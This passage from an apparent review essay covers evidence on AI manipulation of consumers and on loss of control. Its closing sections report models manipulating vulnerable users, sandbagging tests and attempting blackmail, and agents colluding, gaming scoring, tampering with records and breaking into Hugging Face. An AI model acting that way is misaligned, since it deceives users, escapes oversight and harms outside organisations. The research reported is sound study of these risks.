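Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included buying more than needed and, in the emotional scenarios, blaming oneself for a conflict. Some participants talked to a neutral assistant, some to one with a hidden aim, and some to one with both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

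In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases after talking to the assistant with a hidden aim, compared with 28.3 per cent after talking to the neutral one. The abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent, which is still a large gap. In the emotional scenarios, the shares were 42.3 and 12.8 per cent. The neutral assistant's figures are a necessary baseline because three of the four options were harmful, so even people who changed their minds for no reason would often have chosen a harmful one.

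At least three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative assistant said it was helpful. But the groups were small, participants had no money at stake, and they may have trusted the assistant because scientists had given it to them. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions that might make them vulnerable to distress, and some of those people may be easier to manipulate.

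The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's decisions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found something similar on a larger scale. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro. The model argued for a policy or for an invented investment fund or food supplement, while a comparison group read cards that argued for one side. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, 30.3 per cent of its replies on policy contained one, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive.

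People generally changed their minds about policy and finance more often with the model than with the cards. The results on health were mixed, and in one comparison the cards did better. Using more tactics did not reliably make the model more successful, so a regulator may learn little about how much a chatbot influences people by counting tactics such as guilt trips in its replies. The results also differed between India and the two Western countries, which is a reason for caution about the many experiments with only British or American participants.

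### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, and many earn more the longer a user stays. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used an emotional appeal to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, made no such appeal in 200 goodbyes.

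To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The abstract's "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, since time rose only about sixfold. Pleading was less effective, and a chatbot that said it existed solely for the user kept people for 42 seconds.

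People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed it. Of 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. These replies count as manipulation because they exploit curiosity or good manners to override a decision the user has just announced. The harm in each case is about a minute of someone's time, though a lonely user might lose many such minutes. The tactics may also hurt the firms, since De Freitas and colleagues found in a further experiment that they made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it.

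The audit does not show whether anyone at these companies wanted such replies. Users of some apps write the characters themselves, and language models are trained on a lot of fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can train a model to give the replies that earn the most approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models this way with simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when that brought approval. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

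The fault is hard to find when only 2 per cent of users are vulnerable. A developer who reads 50 conversations picked at random has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none that involves a vulnerable user. Yet in a service with 100 million users, 2 per cent is 2 million people. Williams and Carroll also tried further safety training and a second model that filtered out bad examples, which helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the researchers designed the simulated users' vulnerability, the experiment shows what training can produce but not how many real people would fall for the manipulation.

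Later work has had similar results. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. In "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy" (2025), the company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the one that limited flattery. Flattering everybody is cruder and much easier to notice than singling out vulnerable users. In "Moloch's Bargain" (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small models to win sales from simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

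These results are relevant to fears of both consumer manipulation and loss of control. The pressure on the model comes from a firm's wish for approval or sales, as people who worry about corporations would expect. The model then satisfies that wish by means its developers did not choose. This is misalignment, but not loss of control, because the developers can still withdraw the model, as OpenAI did. Even so, the results provide experimental support for the premise that training does not reliably determine what a system pursues.

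### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments concern political opinions, which researchers can measure before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Giving the models personal information, such as a participant's age, party and existing views, added only 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion, although many people fear that AI will persuade them by knowing all about them. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made more difference. It changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be persuasive.

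Personal information may matter more in shopping, where tastes vary widely. In the book experiment, people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had tailored its pitch to them, although this is only a correlation. A chatbot can also learn a good deal about someone during the conversation, without any prior data on them.

The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate program to predict which replies would change the most minds, and used it to choose among several drafts. This made open-source models more persuasive and about 2 points less accurate, although they had not been instructed to make false claims. False claims do not seem to have made the models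 more persuasive, since a model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. Choosing among drafts also made a model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a seller would not need the best AI.

In June 2026, some of the same researchers compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Debaters who then spent two four-hour sessions studying how the AI would have answered in their place did not clearly improve.

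The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters who had studied it.

The AI was also better than the canvassers at persuading people to give money. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassing firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. All these conversations took place in writing, which suits a language model better than it suits canvassers who are used to talking to people on their doorsteps.

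### From the experiment to daily life

Most of the effect on opinions fades. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed people from the debater and canvasser experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The appeal for Save the Children had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading limits the danger to elections, except just before people vote. It protects shoppers much less, because they have already spent the money by the time they regret a purchase.

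Getting people's attention is also harder in politics than in a shop. Participants were paid to take part, and their conversations with the AI or with human persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that such long conversations would be easy to get outside a paid survey. Shoppers and users of companion apps, by contrast, start the conversation themselves and often want it to continue.

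Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to look the books up online, but real shoppers can read reviews or ask a second chatbot. The participants were also choosing a free book, and people are likely to resist a chatbot's sales pitch more when they would be spending $800 of their own money. On the other hand, a firm can test thousands of sales pitches and talk to the same customer for years, which no experiment has yet imitated. The 61 per cent in the book experiment is therefore a poor forecast of the figure in a real shop, which could be lower or higher.

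How much of this evidence concerns manipulation depends on whether persuasion with facts counts. An AI that changes a voter's mind with accurate, relevant facts is doing what a good teacher does. The appeal for Save the Children probably belongs in the same category, as long as its facts were true. The book chatbot is different because the version that hid its intent let people think they were getting impartial advice. It seldom lied about the books, but true statements can be part of that deception.

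The volume of claims makes some cases harder to classify. In the debater experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check. Participants hardly noticed when more of the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why a larger number of claims was more persuasive. The AI was informing people if each claim gave them another reason to agree, but it was exploiting a weakness if the number alone made a weak case look strong, even where every claim was true.

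## What firms do to consumers in the market

Unlike the participants in the book experiment, customers of real firms spend their own money. The evidence of how firms treat them comes from photographs of prices, settlements, jury verdicts, and documents that software vendors gave to a regulator. Most of it concerns software much simpler than a chatbot, and one of the largest cases involved hardly any AI.

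The usual method starts with a customer's data, such as her past purchases, her location and how long she looks at a page. A model uses the data to predict what she will pay or click. Software then chooses the price, the order of the products, or the timing or wording of a message to bring in the most revenue, and her response becomes data for the next prediction. A firm profits from this method if it earns more than treating every customer the same. That doesn't require such systems and their owners to know more about us than we know ourselves, as Müller claims they do.

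### Two buyers and one item

Suppose an item costs a seller 2, and Ann would pay up to 10 for it and Ben up to 6. If the seller has to charge both the same price, it can make 8 either by charging 10 and selling only to Ann, or by charging 6 and making 4 on each of them. No other single price does better. If the seller knows what each of them would pay, it charges Ann 10 and Ben 6 and makes 12. At a single price of 6, Ann gains 4, because she pays 6 for something worth 10 to her. Individual prices give that 4 to the seller and leave both buyers with no gain.

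The comparison is different if the single price would have been 10, because Ben then goes without, although he would pay three times what the item costs. If Ann would pay 11, for example, the seller earns 9 by charging 11 and only 8 by selling to both at 6, so it has no reason to lower the price. The best economic argument for individual prices is that Ben may be served only under them, since the seller can sell to him without giving Ann a discount. Ben gains nothing here, since he pays all that the item is worth to him, but he would gain if the seller guessed too low. Competition protects both buyers better. If another shop sells the same item for 3, neither of them will pay more than 3, whatever the first shop knows about them.

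The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested individual prices in an experiment at ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers to advertise jobs ("Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare", 2023). They estimated that the best single price would have raised the firm's profit by 55 per cent, because the firm had been charging too little. Individual prices set by machine learning added another 19 per cent. Compared with the best single price, individual prices left customers as a group worse off, but more than 60 per cent of them did better.

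The sponsors of a New York bill against personalised prices cite this firm in *Governor Hochul*, a Bronx Times opinion piece urging the governor to sign the bill. They attribute an 84 per cent increase in profits to the firm's use of customer data. By the economists' figures, charging everybody more would have produced about two-thirds of that increase.

The seller would manipulate Ann by inventing a discount, or by waiting until she is too frightened or exhausted to compare prices. Charging her 10 is not manipulation in itself, since she sees the price and can refuse.

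### What vendors told the regulator

Surveillance pricing means using data about a particular customer to set that customer's price. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered eight companies to hand over documents about tools that could be used for this. Its staff published their first findings in January 2025, based on documents from six of them. The companies, which included Mastercard and McKinsey, had at least 250 clients, such as grocers, clothes shops and online casinos, according to the FTC (2025). Some of the tools set prices for a whole group of stores, while others track one person's clicks and mouse movements and help decide which coupons that person gets. Multiple vendors claimed that their tools supported revenue growth of 2 to 5 per cent, and multiple vendors claimed increases in profit margins of 1 to 4 per cent. These are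 sales claims, and margins can also rise because costs fall.

The most disturbing examples in the staff paper are hypothetical. In one, a shop notices that a customer has chosen fast delivery for infant formula and infers that she is a rushed parent who won't look closely at prices. In another, a betting site sees a visitor's cursor move towards the button that closes the page and shows him a pop-up of popular matches. *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, notes that the paper discusses only hypothetical uses. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said in its press release that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices. The staff paper shows that firms buy and sell tools that can do this, but it doesn't establish that retailers frequently use them this way, or how often a shopper pays more as a result. Some vendors objected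 that their tools did not set individual prices, and the staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

A European Commission study published in 2018 found few personalised prices. Shoppers in eight countries compared offers on 160 websites. About 61 per cent of the sites changed the order of products for different visitors, but prices for identical products differed in only 6 per cent of comparisons, usually by less than 2 per cent. Reordering products is harder to notice than changing prices, and may earn a firm nearly as much. However, the study is old, and a firm that suspects a test can show everyone the same price.

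### The Instacart test

The Trump administration shelved the American investigation, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Groundwork, an economic think tank, ran its own test in September 2025 with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. It chose Instacart, the largest online grocery marketplace in North America, which had bought the AI pricing company Eversight in 2022.

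The researchers asked volunteers to put the same 18 to 20 products in an Instacart basket for the same store at the same time. Most took part by video call. The volunteers sent in screenshots of the prices and didn't buy anything. Of the 437 participants, 193 submitted usable records, covering five Target and Safeway stores in four cities.

Instacart showed different shoppers different prices for 74 per cent of the products. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and for a few products the gap was 23 per cent. The same basket at a Safeway in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper. Basket totals varied by about 7 per cent on average. Groundwork applied that 7 per cent to $17,424, Instacart's estimate of a four-person household's yearly grocery spending, and got about $1,200.

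The widely reported $1,200 figure is a poor estimate of what families lost. Judging by the store totals, the 7 per cent is roughly the gap between the most expensive basket and the cheapest. A family would lose $1,200 only if it always got the highest prices, and only compared with a family that always got the lowest. If Instacart assigns prices at random each time, most of the gains and losses cancel out over a year. The researchers recorded each shopper's prices only once, so they could not tell whether the same people kept paying more.

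They also found no sign that the prices were personalised. Prices did not differ meaningfully by age, race, gender or income, or by past use of Instacart in the tests where they recorded it. Instacart said it had assigned shoppers at random. A sample of 193 is too small to rule out a slight effect, and the company admitted that brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to choose discounts. Still, the test is good evidence of hidden price experiments and almost no evidence of surveillance pricing. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Instacart to Pay $60 Million in FTC Consumer Protection Case* (2025), Instacart complained that the report had "blurred together" price tests, changing prices and surveillance pricing. It was largely right about surveillance pricing. The $60 million in the headline settled a separate case, in which Instacart denied wrongdoing.

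The most manipulative practice in the report, showing shoppers different "original" prices for the same product, received less attention. At one Washington store, every shopper could buy a bottle of Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original price" ranged from $5.29 to $5.59 depending on the shopper. The commission's guidance says that a discount from a fictitious original price can be deceptive. Nobody has established why the crossed-out prices differed.

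Instacart ended the programme on 22 December (Fortune, 2025) but told Consumer Reports (2025) that it would still allow tests of discounts and promotions. Discount tests can produce the same differences in what people pay.

### Laws on personal prices

Since 10 November 2025, New York has required shops to print a notice beside any price that an algorithm set using the customer's personal data. Instacart put the notice on some of its pages but insisted that its price tests used no personal data. According to Newsmax's *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026), the company explained that it calculates fees from delivery addresses and offers some personal incentives. The state's attorney general replied that the notices might not be clear enough and demanded details of the tests. Even from a clear notice, a customer could not learn whether their data had raised or lowered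 the price.

Other lawmakers have gone straight to bans. Maryland's ban, the first by a state, took effect on 1 October 2026. Consumer Reports doubts that it will protect anyone, because it forbids using personal data to raise a price but does not define the normal price. The seller in the example could list the item at 10 for everybody and offer Ben a "discount" of 4. Maryland's law also exempts loyalty schemes and allows different prices for narrow groups. New Jersey's ban covers only groceries but lets shoppers sue (Mondaq, *New Jersey Enacts First-In-The-Nation Private Right Of Action For Surveillance Pricing*, 2026). It takes effect in August 2027.

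Connecticut and the city of Seattle have also passed bans. On 12 November 2026, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. New York's state legislature had passed a broader bill in June. Kallen, Auty and Sebastian (2026), in *How State Actions Are Reshaping Surveillance Pricing Risk*, expect it to be the first ban covering a whole state economy if Governor Kathy Hochul signs it. She had not signed it by mid-November. According to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026), she has until the end of the year, and the bill would still allow loyalty promotions and discounts for pensioners and teachers.

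Some of the evidence behind these laws is weak. The city council treated the Instacart prices as individualised in the explanation quoted in Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. It also said that a former economist at a ride-hailing company had revealed that the app charges more when a customer's phone battery is low. The economist appears to be Keith Chen, who had led Uber's economic research. In 2016 Chen said that people with low batteries were more willing to accept high prices, but that Uber did not use this to set them. Lawmakers can reasonably ban a practice before firms come to depend on it, but they should then present the ban as a precaution.

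The firms' main defence is that they use personal data to offer discounts. Uber's spokesman objected that the city's ban would make it harder for small restaurants with little to spend on marketing to reach customers. Discounts do help people like Ben, but a firm also decides who doesn't get one. In another of the commission staff's hypothetical cases, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they will buy the medicine anyway, so they pay more than the customers who get the discount.

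### Amazon's cancel button

The largest recent American settlement over manipulative design, with Amazon, mostly concerned on-screen buttons. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of signing people up to its Prime subscription without their clear consent and making it hard to leave. Employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. By the commission's count, cancelling took four pages, six clicks and a choice among fifteen options.

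On 17 September 2025 a federal judge held that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' payment details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled the remaining claims on 25 September, soon after the trial began, for $2.5 billion. This included a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, and the claim that it deliberately trapped people in Prime remains an allegation.

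Every customer met much the same obstacles, so the scheme did not depend on predictions about individuals. AI could tailor such obstacles to each customer, as in the example of the commuter, but the case provides no evidence that Amazon did this. The outcome shows that ordinary consumer law can force a very large firm to provide a clear button for declining Prime.

### Feeds that rank by engagement

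Social media platforms use AI to predict which posts a user will click, like or answer, and put those posts at the top of her feed, a practice called ranking by engagement. In "Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media" (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for about 800 users. Among the political posts, 62 per cent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Although the algorithm favoured posts that users were likely to react to, users did not say they preferred the political posts it chose for them.

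It is harder to show that this changes people. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in political polarisation. Meta cooperated in the study, and critics later pointed out that it had changed its usual ranking during part of the period to limit misinformation. In a 2025 experiment, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X, so they didn't need the platform's permission. Moving hostile political posts down for about ten days made participants feel warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a scale of 100, a small change in a short experiment.

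For consumers, the more relevant harm is lost time. In "Digital Addiction" (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some smartphone users to cut back and gave others a tool to set their own limits. Using a model, they estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. This is some of the best evidence that platforms earn money from users' lack of self-control. But the figure depends on the model, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of AI ranking from the effects of notifications or friends who expect a reply.

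### Two juries

Two American juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal.

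The Los Angeles verdict is stronger evidence than a settlement, because jurors heard both sides. But they only had to find it more likely than not that the companies' negligence was a substantial cause of one person's harm. The defence blamed difficulties in the plaintiff's family. Her lawyers blamed recommendation algorithms, endless scrolling and autoplaying videos, and the verdict does not show how much each contributed. Endless scrolling does not require AI, although it would keep people scrolling for less time if the feed were dull.

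A California law signed on 10 September 2026 forbids addictive features for users under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### Cambridge Analytica

The Cambridge Analytica case is a warning against taking a firm's word that its use of personal data works. In the mid-2010s, about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality quiz. Facebook at the time also let the quiz's developer collect data on their friends, who had never agreed to have their data collected or used this way. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people and claimed it could infer voters' personalities and send them advertisements to match. In 2019 Facebook accepted a $5 billion penalty from the Federal Trade Commission over its handling of users' privacy.

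There is little evidence that the targeting changed votes. Britain's data protection regulator, which had seized the company's servers, reported in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard and that its own staff had doubted its public claims. Müller wrote only that such influence may harm people's autonomy "if successful". In "The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on how people vote.

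The best-known evidence for personality targeting comes from product advertising. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that advertisements for a beauty product led to up to 50 per cent more purchases when matched to people's personalities than when mismatched. Other researchers objected that Facebook's software had chosen which users in each group saw the advertisements, so the groups may have differed from the start. In the conversations with British adults, too, personal information added very little to a chatbot's political persuasiveness. Taking people's data without permission is a wrongful breach of privacy even if the advertisements fail, but it does not prove manipulation.

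### Advertisements in chatbots

People tell chatbots what they want and often what worries them, so a firm that runs one can profile them without stolen data. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for people on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not sell conversations to advertisers. The same month, Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no advertising and mocked the idea in a Super Bowl commercial. Anthropic earns most of its money from business customers, so it gives up less revenue by refusing advertisements than OpenAI would.

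OpenAI puts ads in a labelled box under ChatGPT's answers, whereas the chatbot in the book experiment praised sponsored books in the replies themselves. There is no public evidence that OpenAI lets advertisers influence what ChatGPT recommends, but that could change. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who left OpenAI over its decision to run ads, argued in the New York Times that advertising revenue would push the company to override its own rules, as she thinks happened at Facebook. Researchers can test her prediction by asking ChatGPT the same questions many times, before and after a brand starts to advertise, and counting how often the answers favour that brand.

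### Relevance and consent

Firms also say that data makes advertisements more relevant and that customers agree to its use. Some evidence suggests that advertising does little harm. Facebook showed no advertisements to a small group of users for years. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, some of them at Meta, asked people with and without advertisements how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The two groups asked for nearly the same amount, a little over $31. Advertisements evidently didn't make Facebook much less valuable to its users, though the study didn't measure whether they had bought things they didn't need. But when Eduardo Abrahão Schnadower Mustri, Idris Adjerid and Alessandro Acquisti compared products in targeted advertisements with what people could find by searching, the advertised products tended to come from lower-quality sellers, and identical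 items were often cheaper elsewhere.

The argument from consent is weaker, because few people know what they have agreed to. According to Consumer Reports, one customer of the supermarket chain Kroger used a state privacy law to request their data and received a 62-page profile. Kroger's profiles include guesses about shoppers' income, education and family size. Someone who joins a loyalty scheme for the discounts has probably agreed to some record of what they buy, but has hardly agreed to inferences they have never seen.

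## Tests and incidents that bear on loss of control

Most of the evidence on consumers concerns harm that has already happened, whereas a permanent loss of control over AI has not happened, so researchers can only look for signs that it could. For control to be lost permanently, AI systems would have to pursue goals that nobody intended, be able to act on them outside the laboratory, and be impossible to stop. The agent that copied itself to avoid a repair would meet the first two conditions, but it would meet the third only if nobody could find every copy.

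Until 2026 the evidence came mostly from tests. In July of that year, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

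OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, although METR says no important details were removed beyond those marked in the text. The records were so long that the researchers left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

### Unintended ends

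In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for covert action, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. "Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training", by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, reports the results. In one test, a model taking a chemistry exam finds a notice that its developers will not release a model that scores above 50 per cent. OpenAI's o3 sometimes reasoned that it should get answers wrong on purpose, and then did so. Across all the tests, o3 acted covertly 13 per cent of the time and the smaller o4-mini 8.7 per cent. The researchers then trained both models to reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting, and the rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent.

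This roughly thirtyfold drop may overstate the improvement, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use. After the training, the models remarked more often that the situation was probably a test. Covert action became rarer when the researchers made such remarks more frequent, and more common when they made them less frequent.

These situations were contrived, since the researchers designed them to give a model a reason to deceive. The scenario in Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (2025) was even more contrived. A model handling email at a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers conceded that the scenario left the model few other options, and said they knew of no such case in real use. They said their purpose was to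 find failures before they happen, not to estimate how often they happen. They also found that Claude attempted blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. This counts against the suspicion that the model was only playing along with an obvious story.

Models also cheat without being given a special reason to. According to *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that every leading model it had recently tested tried to cheat at least sometimes.

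The attack on Hugging Face began as cheating of this kind. The test, called ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a particular program through one specified weakness, with a warning that any other method would fail. Some tasks were impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the test's designers had intended. OpenAI says that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents with an impossible task looked for a way to make the scoring program pass them anyway.

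METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the task, and sometimes asked whether the attack was ethical. One of them concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join, but such restraint was very rare. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to. Early accounts portrayed the agents as more innocent. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that OpenAI's models might not even have considered the work cheating, which METR's findings contradict. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That claim holds up fairly well, because some agents avoided deleting or restarting anything.

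The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. METR analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that this was the main motive of about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts. Within hours of starting to share information, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they expected a second program to read their records and disqualify them for using the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have received full marks without attacking anybody.

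The agents were therefore pursuing the goal of their task, a passing score, while disobeying the instructions on how to reach it. This is specification gaming on a very large scale, far from a wish to be rid of people. But it resembles what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, because 66 of the 100 agents gave a broader interest in login credentials or shared computing resources as one of their reasons. Many also tried to tamper with their own records. In the cases METR saw, they did this to fool the scoring program, and there was little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

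OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Attempts to access off-limits parts of the system increased over one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. These findings, like those on models that learned to manipulate simulated users, support the premise that training does not reliably determine what a system pursues.

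Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence that models pursue goals nobody intended. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) attributes the break-ins to a misconfigured test and puts them in a different category from the escape at OpenAI. An agent told to attack a practice target can attack a real company without disobeying anyone if its testers have mistakenly connected it to the internet.

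### The ability to act on them

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Most of the tasks involve software and have a clear right answer, so the time horizon is a weaker guide to work that depends on persuading people or handling physical objects.

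A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for judging whether an agent could carry out a takeover. Suppose an agent completes half of its 12-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail in each hour. It would complete only about 3 per cent of 60-hour tasks (0.5⁵). Sharing work among agents may overcome this limit. METR judged that the agents at OpenAI together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

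OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages and files for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 in five days. They divided up the work, set up mailboxes and developed digital signatures to prevent impersonation. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

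Hugging Face was the main victim, but the agents also misused a customer's account at another company and broke into an application run by a third party. The only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets connected with hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

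The other incidents also reached real systems. At Anthropic, a harmful software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 computers, the Anadolu Agency reported. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer, though probing a website is less serious than breaking into it. The UK institute found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*). That is about 8 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 4 to 15 per cent.

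In late September the institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web reported that, in a full simulation, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off, so these are not the rates to expect from the version on sale. The difference between the models may reflect skill as much as a tendency to attack, since a model must be capable of an attack to complete it.

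Published counts of incidents vary widely. Cross counts five cases in the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. METR has documented dozens more across the major companies, according to The Decoder. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. That total probably includes many minor events, and until companies agree on what to count, nobody can use these figures to tell whether the problem is growing.

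None of these incidents shows that AI systems could keep running without their owners. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, with a limited budget for each task, and neither OpenAI nor METR reports that any of them copied its model to a computer outside the company. A system that cannot copy itself elsewhere stops when its developer turns it off.

### Whether people could stop them

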